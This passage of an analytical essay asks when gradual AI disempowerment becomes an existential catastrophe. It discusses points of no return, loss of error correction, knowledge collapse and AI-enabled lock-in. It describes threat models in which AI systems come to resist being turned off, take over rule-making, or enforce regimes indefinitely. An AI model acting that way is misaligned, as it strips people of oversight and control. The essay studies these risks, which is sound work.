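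*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues against basing the definition on value at all, because such definitions depend on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. (Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.) Cotton-Barratt and Ord can reply that by "value" they mean whatever people care about, so someone who prizes self-government can count its loss heavily. But then people with different values can disagree about when the catastrophe happened. In year 30, a resident who cares about self-government would find a great loss where one who cares only about comfort would find little.

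### Whose probabilities count

Greaves shows that "causes the loss of expected value" can mean several things.

The simplest option is to leave out expectations and judge an event by how the future actually turns out. People then can't be certain at the time whether an event qualifies, but this is only a limited problem for policy. If a takeover would very probably destroy most of the value of the future, a government can know in advance that preventing it reduces existential risk.

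Anyone who judges ex ante has to choose which probabilities to use and how to update them. Greaves tests the options on her "Secret lock-in" case, described earlier, in which a dictatorship is permanent but only its inner core knows. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the future is worth 80 if people can overthrow the regime and 5 if they can't, with extinction at 0. The public has good reason to think there is only a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, so on its evidence the expected value is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 = 72.5. Then the public finds proof that the regime is permanent.

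One way to assess this discovery is by conditioning, the ordinary way of learning from evidence, in which people discard every possibility that doesn't fit what they have found. The regime is permanent in nearly all the remaining possibilities, so the expected value drops by 93%, to about 5, and the discovery itself would count as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which takes each possibility and changes only whether the public makes the discovery and anything the discovery would cause. In possibilities where people could overthrow the regime, they still can, although they now have misleading evidence that they can't. The expected value stays at 72.5, so the discovery isn't a catastrophe. The technique comes from decision theory, where philosophers use it for choices that are evidence of a good outcome but do not cause it.

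With imaging, how bad the takeover is judged to be depends on how one describes it. The expected value falls only to 72.5 if the event is "a dictatorship takes over" and people would give the regime a 90% chance of being removable, but it falls to 5 if the event is "a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow takes over". In a slow decline, most people would describe the decisive year in mild terms, such as "the legislature postpones a training programme".

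The other way to get Greaves's verdict is to use real chances instead of anyone's evidence. When the regime took over, the chance that it would last rose to nearly 1, whether or not the public knew. The later discovery doesn't change that chance, so it can't be the catastrophe. Greaves means chances of the kind that appear in theories about people and states. President Kennedy gave such a chance when he put the risk of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The chances can't be those of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1, and no event could ever lower the expected value.

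Greaves leans towards evidence and imaging because it is unclear which theory should supply these chances, since psychology and the social sciences describe the world at different levels. But her preferred version has trouble with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and that people judge it in 2023. Their evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened changes nothing, and by their present evidence it was not a catastrophe. Greaves suggests that they could go back to the evidence from before 2010. A slow decline has no single date like this, because each year's loss becomes part of the evidence before the next year's loss arrives, so people would have to choose how far back to go.

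### A decline of 1% a month

Greaves's definition for an interval, which uses real chances, needs no single event, but its verdict depends on which two times one compares.

Suppose that the expected value above extinction falls by 1% a month. After n months, the fraction lost is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The value never falls by a large fraction in a single month, but half of it is gone after 69 months (just under six years) and 90% after 230 months (just over 19 years).

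| Length of the interval | Fraction lost | Catastrophe if the threshold is 50%? | Catastrophe if the threshold is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | No | No |
| 5 years | 45% | No | No |
| 6 years | 52% | Yes | No |
| 19 years | 89.9% | Yes | No |
| 20 years | 91% | Yes | Yes |

With the lower of Greaves's two thresholds, 50%, every government that served a five-year term could truthfully say that no existential catastrophe occurred while it was in office, but a historian who divided the same decline into six-year periods would find a catastrophe in each.

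Allowing intervals of any length doesn't help, because a loss of 1% a decade would then also become an existential catastrophe, after about 690 years. Excluding such cases requires setting a maximum interval, and that choice is as arbitrary as the choice of fraction.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord are willing to count successive catastrophes, which makes the result stranger. A value that declines by 1% a month halves six times in forty years. If each halving counts as an event, each is an existential catastrophe, although the first removes half of the original value and the sixth removes less than 2% of it.

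Greaves has a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness. She thinks the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague, so a definition should be vague in the same way. (Whether vagueness undermines the idea that many small steps can add up to a catastrophe is a separate problem.) Twenty years of this decline would be a catastrophe on either threshold, and only its date is in dispute. People don't need the date to decide whether to act. If humanity's future is as valuable as these writers believe, saving 1% of it is worth a great deal of effort, so people have a strong reason to act in the first month. But a law that imposes duties once a catastrophe begins would need a date, and this definition can't supply one without further choices.

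### Whether there is a single date

In the comments on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a reader objects that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. Suppose, the reader says, that someone wants to catch a falling ball in a net. The ball speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second. A net that can stop it at up to 19.6 metres per second has to catch it within 2 seconds, while a net that can stop it at twice that speed has 4. It would be odd to work out the deadline first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

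The same is true of year 22. If residents found a way to train people in half the time, they could start as late as year 25, when they would need 4.75 years and have 5 left. Kokotajlo replies that he did tie the date to a particular "we", a group of people with some influence now that they might later lose. This is a fair answer, since a date can be relative to a group without being arbitrary. But a prime minister and a hospital doctor in the same country may then have different points of no return.

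The same reader also doubts that anyone could find such a date in practice. Influence over the future depends on so many things that it would be surprising if everything went wrong at a single event. In the reader's view, people lost some of their chance when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to make AI safe, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo's post mentions that control may slip away over several years, and that this may already have begun. But the reader thinks he treats this as an afterthought, when the loss is actually continuous and any single date only approximates it.

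Kokotajlo answers that he measures from the influence people have now, so earlier losses do not count. The point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone. He also offers to label the single date as a simplified model. Another commenter defends the simplification by comparing it to a film about an asteroid, in which the last chance to deflect it comes well before the impact. Someone choosing a career probably doesn't need a more precise idea than that.

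But if each generation measures the loss from its own present, a steady decline never reaches the point of no return. If influence falls by 1% a month, 90% of today's influence will be gone in 230 months. People who repeat the calculation in ten years will also get 230 months, although their influence will have fallen to 30% of today's level. To avoid this, people would have to fix a starting date and keep to it.

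A better defence is that some remedies work only if people complete them. AI's share of decisions in the invented country rises smoothly, but there is a definite last chance to prevent the change in year 30 because a half-finished training programme would not stop it. If half a programme saved half of the residents' influence, there would be no last chance, and each year of delay would reduce the influence that could be saved. So whether a decline has a point of no return depends on the available remedies as well as on the decline. A treaty that is useless until every major country signs it could create a fairly definite point of no return, but teaching people to check an AI system's answers probably could not, because each person taught helps a little.

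### Hard and soft points of no return

Some later writers distinguish a hard point of no return from a soft one. The hard point comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn them off but no longer want to, because their economy, armed forces or even romantic relationships depend on them. These writers expect the soft point to come first and to be about as difficult to reverse.

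Kokotajlo's example of profitable systems that nobody can muster the votes to restrain is a soft point of no return. The distinction also shows that the phrase "available course of action" is ambiguous. A shutdown may be available to engineers, who know how to do it, but not to a government that would lose office if it ordered one.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, and then restored it for paying users because people liked it. This is weak evidence for a soft point of no return, since the decision concerned one product and OpenAI could still withdraw it later. But it shows that users' attachment to an AI system can make it harder to shut down, even if the system does not resist.

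The obvious objection is that political will can return after it is lost, so losing it doesn't seem to be a point of no return. If AI caused mass unemployment, voters might elect a government that opposed it, or politicians already in office might change their minds.

One reply is to reserve the term for a more extreme condition, in which AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern remains. This answers the objection but makes the soft point very hard to identify, because a captured legislature would vote the same way as one that sincerely sees no need for regulation.

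Someone who uses expected value has less difficulty, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition doesn't require the loss to be final. If political will collapses and is unlikely to recover, expected value may fall far enough for the collapse to count as an existential catastrophe. If the will recovers anyway, the recovery may be a eucatastrophe. This accounts for the fluctuation, but it requires giving up the claim that there was no way back.

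The best reply is that political will helps only if it returns while the remedy can still work. Suppose that the invented country's majority for rebuilding disappears in year 18. If it returns in year 21, the work takes 7.5 years and ends in time, in year 28.5. If it returns in year 24, the work takes 9 years and ends in year 33, three years too late. In that second case, year 18 was the practical point of no return, though nobody could have been sure of it then because it depended on what voters would want six years later. The supply failure in year 36 might produce the country's largest ever majority for rebuilding, but the last chance to begin would have passed fourteen years earlier.

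## The view that the catastrophe is losing the ability to notice and correct errors

Nobody in the invented country had been able to check the AI systems' work for seven years when residents missed their last chance to start rebuilding, in year 22. One could therefore date the catastrophe to the loss of this ability, or of the society's wider capacity to correct course, which is its ability to notice that something is going wrong, agree on a remedy and carry it out. If this capacity matters most, a society that has lost it has already suffered the decisive loss, even if its people are still doing well.

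An example with invented numbers shows why the loss might matter so early. Suppose a society has a 2% chance each year of making a serious mistake, such as adopting a harmful medical policy. If people can notice and reverse their mistakes, each one leads to a few bad years, but if they can't, the first mistake is permanent. The chance of avoiding a mistake for 50 years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so a society that can no longer correct its mistakes has about a 64% chance of making a permanent one within 50 years. In the first year, before any mistake, its people may be as well off as ever, but in Greaves's terms the expected value of their future has already fallen.

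### Noticing, agreeing and acting

The capacity to notice and correct errors has three parts, and the Montreal Protocol needed all of them. Researchers noticed the danger to the ozone layer, governments agreed on a remedy, and manufacturers carried it out. A society can lose one of these parts and keep the others.

Residents of the invented country lose much of their ability to notice faults in the systems' work with the retirements in year 15, though they would still notice a hospital running out of fuel. In year 30 they lose the power to act, because they can no longer change the rules. No single date marks the loss of their ability to agree, but by year 34, 80% of them are satisfied, so anyone who had noticed the problem would struggle to persuade the others, especially if people's standards had adjusted to their circumstances.

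Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction", and may cause kinds of harm that people can't recognise in advance. AI decisions could become too complex for people to review without help from more AI, which would make faults harder to notice. People could also find it harder to agree that something is wrong, because societies learn slowly. People took decades to grow wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and AI may produce new dangers faster than they can learn to recognise them.

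Most bad policies don't take away people's ability to repeal them. A country that adopts a wasteful pension scheme can wait for clear evidence of waste and then replace it. Waiting is much riskier if a policy weakens people's ability to gather evidence or act on it.

### Popper's test

The philosopher Karl Popper based his test of a political system on a similar idea. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that political philosophers should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, instead of concentrating on who should rule, as they had since Plato. He called a system a democracy if people can remove their rulers without bloodshed, for example through an election, and a tyranny if they can remove them only through a successful revolution.

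Even a kind and competent dictator fails this test from the start. Popper proposed it because nobody can count on having good rulers, so a society needs a way to recover from bad ones. The same reasoning supports the view that a society can suffer a decisive loss while its outcomes are still good.

But Popper was thinking of human rulers. In year 34, residents of the invented country could vote out every minister, and the new ministers would inherit the same AI systems and rules. The country would pass Popper's test as he wrote it, though the election would change very little. A more suitable test is whether people can peacefully replace whatever makes the decisions, including an AI system. The country fails that test from year 30.

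It would still pass Popper's test in year 15, because residents could replace a bad system, even though they might not be able to tell that it was bad. Popper's test mainly concerns the power to act, so it should be paired with a test of whether people can notice that a system is bad.

Popper also recommended reforming society in small steps, because people can see what a small reform has done and undo it if necessary. This works only if someone evaluates each step before taking the next. In the invented country, each step is small, since AI's share of decisions grows by only 2 percentage points a year, but as the country automates, it loses the people who could evaluate these steps.

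### Which states people can still recover from

A model of water pollution gives a simple example of good conditions that people can no longer preserve. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) models a lake that becomes eutrophic, or overloaded with nutrients, if phosphorus from farms exceeds a limit. In some cases, the lake is still in good condition but will pass that limit even if the farmers do everything they can to prevent it, and testing only the current state of the water would not reveal the problem.

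Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, offer a general theory of such cases, which they developed for the Earth's climate and environment. They start with a system that changes by itself, a set of states that people consider desirable, and the management options with which people can influence the system. They then classify each state by where management could lead from there. The main regions have names borrowed from landscapes:

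| Region | Conditions now | What management can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Good | Conditions stay good even if people stop managing |
| Glade | Good | People can reach a shelter without going through a bad period |
| Lake | Good | People can keep conditions good by managing forever, or go through a bad period to reach a shelter |
| Backwater | Good | People can keep conditions good by managing forever, but can't reach a shelter |
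| Abyss | Good or bad | Good conditions can last or return only for a limited time |
| Trench | Bad | Nothing will make conditions good again |

Conditions in the first four regions may look identical to the people living there. The difference between a shelter and a backwater appears only when management stops. *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (2019) gives an example from a simplified model of the climate and the economy, in which a program learned by trial and error when to change policy. A society that had built up enough knowledge of renewable energy by a certain point reached a shelter, where any policy would keep it within safe limits. A society with too little could end up in the backwaters, where it had to keep managing "over and over again" to stay within those limits.

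People in a lake face a harder choice, between what Heitzig and colleagues call eventual safety and uninterrupted desirability. A government might face this choice if it wanted to replace AI systems with newly trained people, who would make worse decisions for several years. Voters would feel the effects of those decisions immediately, while the benefit would be protection against a failure that might never happen.

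In the invented country, the desirable states are those in which residents can change the rules. Their only management option is the rebuilding programme from the year-22 calculation. This classification assumes that the people it trained would train their own successors, so that the protection would last without further measures. Year 15 is in a glade, because rebuilding would take 4.5 years and residents would keep their power throughout. Year 22 is at the edge of the glade, because it is the last year from which they can reach the shelter. Between then and year 30 the country is in an abyss, where residents can still change the rules but can't preserve their power to do so, and from year 30 it is in a trench.

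The classification of year 15 depends on what happens after the programme ends. If residents had to defend it forever against pressure to automate, year 15 would be in a backwater instead.

In either case, the retirements don't move the country out of its region, because the programme is still possible afterwards. The theory doesn't fully capture the capacity to correct course, because it covers what management could achieve but not whether anyone would know it was needed. Suppose only the retired checkers could have shown residents why they needed the programme. After year 15 it would still be possible, but nobody would have a reason to propose it. If we count only the options that residents might realistically take, the country leaves the glade in year 15, seven years before the calculated deadline.

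### Epistemic security

A society's ability to notice problems depends on its epistemic health. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) study a related property, epistemic security, which is a society's ability to avert threats to the processes that produce and distribute reliable information. A society can have good epistemic health but poor epistemic security, for example if its newspapers are excellent but all belong to one heavily indebted company.

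Some of the threats Seger and colleagues describe hinder agreement about a problem more than its detection. Publishers competing for attention have reasons to sacrifice accuracy to attract readers. People form close-knit communities that reject information challenging their views, and strong group identities push these communities further apart. New technologies also make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. In such a society, scientists might detect a problem early and still fail to convince enough people that it exists.

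Seger and colleagues developed their analysis in workshops, where they worked through invented but plausible crises and looked for ways to protect timely decisions. This method can show how a society might fail, but not how likely the failure is or whether epistemic security is getting worse. Unlike a crisis, a slow loss of influence may also give people no obvious reason to look for information, so a society could handle every crisis in the workshops well and still miss the loss.

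### How AI could erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a society could lose its general knowledge even though each person uses AI sensibly. In the model, a good decision requires both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work and what symptoms the patient has. Specific knowledge is useless by itself, because a doctor who doesn't understand the disease can't interpret the symptoms.

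People acquire knowledge about their own problems and general knowledge through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own software and also learns something that would help others. Most of the personal reward comes from the fix, so people decide how hard to work without counting their contribution to general knowledge. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases, technologies and financial products appear, so each generation has to replenish it.

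In the basic version of the model, AI gives people specific advice but adds nothing to general knowledge. Better advice reduces the reward for learning, so people learn less, and their community accumulates less general knowledge. The next generation then has even less reason to learn, because specific knowledge is less useful to people with less general knowledge.

The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely a community knows the relevant facts. It changes from one period to the next according to

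X(next) = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (X + λIe)]

Here e is each person's learning effort, I is the size of the community that shares what it learns, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the facts change. More effort or a larger community raises the stock, while faster change lowers it.

Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, and the critical value in the model is 4. At that elasticity, a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third. When X is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the stock falls to a tenth of an already low level, the two change as follows:

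| Elasticity of effort | Effort needed falls to | Effort people make falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/100 | 1/10 |
| 4 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| 6 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |

If the elasticity is below 4, effort falls more slowly than the need for it, so a small stock of knowledge recovers. More accurate AI still lowers the level at which the stock settles, and that level approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit. If the elasticity is above 4, a small stock shrinks to zero.

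A society with a high elasticity can still keep a large stock of general knowledge if its AI is not too accurate. Its knowledge then has a tipping point, below which it falls towards zero and above which it recovers. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a certain accuracy, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the complete-collapse threshold, every society ends up with no general knowledge, however much it started with.

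This loss can begin while outcomes are improving. When more accurate AI first arrives, people still have the general knowledge that earlier generations built up, so they make better decisions with less effort. A survey at that point would find most people pleased, as in year 34 of the invented country, even if the AI had already passed the complete-collapse threshold. Unlike in the mildest form of gradual disempowerment, the good period has to end, because the AI's specific advice is worthless once people's general knowledge has gone.

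### What the knowledge-collapse model cannot show

Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely theoretical" and do not estimate the elasticity for any real group of people. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, makes this one of its main objections. Without an estimate, nobody can tell whether a given profession is in the range where knowledge can collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory training probably lowers the elasticity in medicine, because doctors have to study for a minimum number of years no matter what AI can do.

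The critique also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. This is a fair criticism of the basic version, since AI can already make discoveries where a computer can check the answers, as in games and formal mathematical proofs. An extension of the model drops the assumption. If AI adds even a little general knowledge in every period, the stock never reaches zero, though it can still settle at a low level. The prediction of a complete loss of knowledge is therefore less robust than the more modest result that people learn and share less.

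Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each generation makes one choice about effort and is then replaced by the next, so no older people are around to teach younger ones. This matters for the invented country, where retired checkers could teach for several years after year 15 if someone asked them to. Overlapping generations would give residents more time to react, but the extra time wouldn't help if younger people saw no reason to learn.

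There is some evidence that people contribute less to shared knowledge when they can ask AI instead. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But general knowledge loses nothing when a programmer asks a chatbot a question that others have already answered many times, instead of posting it. The decline would be more worrying if it were concentrated in new and difficult questions.

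The model also leaves out much of what correcting errors involves. Everyone in it knows how accurate the AI is, and nobody has to discover a hidden fault or persuade others that it exists. So the model gives a reason to expect people to lose the knowledge they would need to detect faults, but doesn't show how many they would miss.

The remedy that Acemoglu and colleagues derive also depends on the missing numbers. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the Stone Center's summary of their paper, describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild general knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. For very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the paper's formulas put the best cap at 80% or more of the complete-collapse threshold. A regulator aiming for the best cap would therefore have little room for error and would not know exactly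 where the threshold was. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers such a cap politically infeasible and recommends better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, better pooling always helps.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

A fully trained doctor can get worse at a task after handing part of it to a machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four clinics in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Late in 2021, the clinics began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days but not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrived with those in the three months after.

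The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4%. This fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

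But the clinics did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and they carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the year in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Patients in the second period may therefore have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

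The results with AI switched on make this harder to dismiss. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI, compared with 28.4% unaided before AI arrived. Yet an analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because exposure to AI had already worsened the unaided examinations used for comparison. A change in the patients would also explain why both the aided and unaided rates were lower after AI arrived.

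The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start, which could partly reflect an unusually good first period. The doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, so it would be surprising if they had lost much of their underlying skill in three months. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI. If the doctors had only become less attentive on days without AI, they could probably recover quickly.

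The follow-up so far is mixed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill. A later editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal". Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work both with and without AI, in a random order.

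The study is weak evidence that AI permanently damages expertise, but it shows how people could detect such damage. The researchers could measure a fall only because the clinics still did some examinations without AI and recorded the results. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have no such comparison, and might discover the loss only when the system failed. In the invented country, ministries could have had people make a small share of decisions unaided, which would have preserved the skill and revealed any decline in it.

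### Dependence on experts

A sceptic could object that societies have always depended on expertise that few people can check. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft engine, and most patients can't evaluate a surgeon's technique. People have also long worried about losing mental abilities. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* treats the long record of such alarms as evidence against the knowledge-collapse model.

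This objection defeats any version of the view that requires ordinary citizens to understand the systems they depend on. But a patient who can't judge a surgeon can usually find another surgeon who can. Hospitals can compare death rates, and courts can hear expert witnesses on both sides. A society can correct its experts' mistakes as long as some people are able to check them, have a reason to do so, and can get others to listen. A few such people can be enough, but the invented country has none after year 15.

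Other AI systems might do the checking instead, as surgeons check other surgeons, if they were independent enough of each other. If developers trained all the systems on similar data, the systems might share blind spots and approve each other's mistakes. Human experts share blind spots too, but they can sometimes learn about them from patients, journalists or rivals from a different tradition.

People also have to trust the checkers. The Loop's *Why democracies need epistemic infrastructures* treats the Brexit-era complaint that people "have had enough of experts" as a symptom of deeper problems in the relationship between democracies and knowledge. A country could have thousands of competent checkers and still fail to correct its errors if most voters ignored them. The retirements in year 15 would then matter less, because residents would already have lost the ability to agree.

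### Whether AI could correct errors better than people

A stronger objection is that AI may improve error correction. It can look for fraud in millions of transactions and compare a ministry's promises with its results. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* argues that technology has made it easier than ever to provide information that guides good decisions. It adds that recipients must also be responsive to it, which access alone doesn't guarantee.

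The benefit also depends on how people use the systems. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model AI that combines people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves learning across a broad range of conditions. Systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning in all the conditions considered, but replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. So the invented country might learn more from separate systems for its courts, banks and hospitals than from one system for all three.

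Even excellent AI would not necessarily preserve people's ability to correct course, because a system can correct errors only by some standard. An AI system might reduce waiting times in every hospital while residents came to care more about having a doctor who knew them. Its skill would help them get what they wanted only if they could change its goals. Otherwise, it would keep getting better at reducing waiting times.

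Defenders of AI could accept this and argue that the exchange is still worthwhile. Suppose AI reduced the yearly chance of a serious mistake from 2% to 0.1%, but people could no longer reverse one. The chance of a permanent mistake within 50 years would be only about 5%, which many people might accept in return for avoiding the ordinary mistakes of human government. Over 500 years it would be 39%, so someone who cares a lot about the distant future has more reason to refuse. Both figures assume that the 0.1% is accurate, and after year 15 residents would have to rely on the AI systems for that number.

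## The view that the catastrophe is permanent lock-in

After year 15, residents of the invented country could no longer check the AI systems' work, but they could still train people to do it. Some would therefore say that this was not yet a catastrophe. In their view, a decline becomes catastrophic only when it ends in lock-in, a state that sustains itself indefinitely despite attempts to change it. They would date the catastrophe to year 30, when the systems that enforced the rules also gained control over amending them.

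People who hold this view call only a permanent loss a catastrophe because bad regimes have so far always ended or changed. People who lose their influence for a century may suffer terribly, but their descendants can regain it and still have most of the future ahead of them. If the loss never ends, every later generation bears it. The view therefore matters only if a society can make an arrangement last indefinitely, which none has yet done.

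### How AI could keep a regime in place

Holden Karnofsky conceded in a Cold Takes post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, that he had no in-depth technical report supporting the idea that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) made the case in detail in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers then set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years. They argue only that this is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would do it.

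Such an institution would first need to preserve its founders' values. Earlier founders could leave only written instructions, which never cover everything. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An institution with advanced AI could store a whole mind that had discussed the founders' wishes with them at length, and consult it about each new case.

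An institution can also correct errors in its digital records by comparing copies. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of error falls to about 0.03%, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001%. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart.

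The institution would also need agents who carried out those values faithfully. Past rulers depended on officials and soldiers with desires of their own, some of whom launched coups or stood aside while others did. AI systems could replace them, but developers don't yet know how to make AI reliably pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive checks.

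Even a faithful system might change its goals as it learned about the world. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state, or ask an unaltered copy whether it approved of a decision. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed. If it still feared a change of values, it could suppress philosophy or halt technological progress.

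Finally, the institution would have to survive the things that usually end or change regimes.

| Source of change | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of communist states | AI systems do not age |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant institution could control new inventions, and the supply of major ones may run out |
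| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | AI could staff the army and watch for plots |
| Natural disasters | Dust from an asteroid or supervolcano could block sunlight and ruin harvests | AI needs no harvests and could use nuclear power |

These sources of change have not all mattered equally. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without ageing. Removing one source of change may therefore have little effect while the others remain.

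Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storing values and surviving disruption. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to those values, because they can't identify every possible cause of drift. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that future regimes must fall just because past ones did, but nobody has tested it on a real institution.

### Lock-in without a dictator

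Much of this argument concerns people who want to preserve their values and have the power to do so. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such people, only firms and governments that adopt AI to keep up with their rivals. Their competition would cause change, since one group of AI systems could keep displacing another.

However, AI-run companies and states could replace each other for centuries without any returning power to humans. People would then be permanently excluded from power, even though no particular ruler or set of values lasted. This kind of lock-in can happen without anyone's values being copied perfectly, as long as institutions never again need people or have another reason to share power with them.

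Residents of the invented country lose the power to change the rules in year 30, but its neighbours could still intervene. On a strict reading, the catastrophe occurs in year 30 only if no outside country can or will help.

### Persistence as a matter of degree

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill questions whether "lock-in" is the best term. The word suggests a state that nobody can leave, but some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change their society and never do.

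Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by defining lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill considers this the best definition he knows, but points out that it has no sharp cutoff, because someone has to decide how much uncertainty is "notable".

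He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has this property if it could easily have gone differently and its effects both last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change the expected value of the future. A society can have more or less of it, so a decline may gradually become more permanent without becoming permanent in any particular year.

MacAskill explains how this could happen with what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government secures its power for 10 years and uses them to secure another 20, which it uses to secure another 40. Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has about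 an 81% chance of lasting forever.

The decisive period may therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. In the invented country, the arrangement in year 30 might be secure for only a decade, but the systems could use that time to make the arrangement last longer.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The figure is his own judgement, and a fall in variance could lead to either a good or a bad future.

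### Feedback between language models and their users

Beliefs might also become locked in without anyone controlling them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and make people more confident in them. Developers then train new models on what those people write, and the cycle continues.

Their mathematical model has N participants, one AI system and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes imperfect measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, which the AI has built from everyone's earlier estimates. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence twice. The group never settles on the correct number if

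(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. The left side is the factor by which old confidence grows each time it passes from the AI to the people and back. At 1.1, old evidence gains 10% in weight on every round trip, so the group's early errors outweigh its later measurements. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. (Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each source less weight in a larger group.)

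Two limits make the result less alarming. It shows that the group's estimate will not be exactly right, but it doesn't establish how large the error will be. The error also lasts only while trust in the AI stays high. If trust later fell enough to bring the left side below 1, the old confidence would fade and new measurements would move the estimate back towards the truth.

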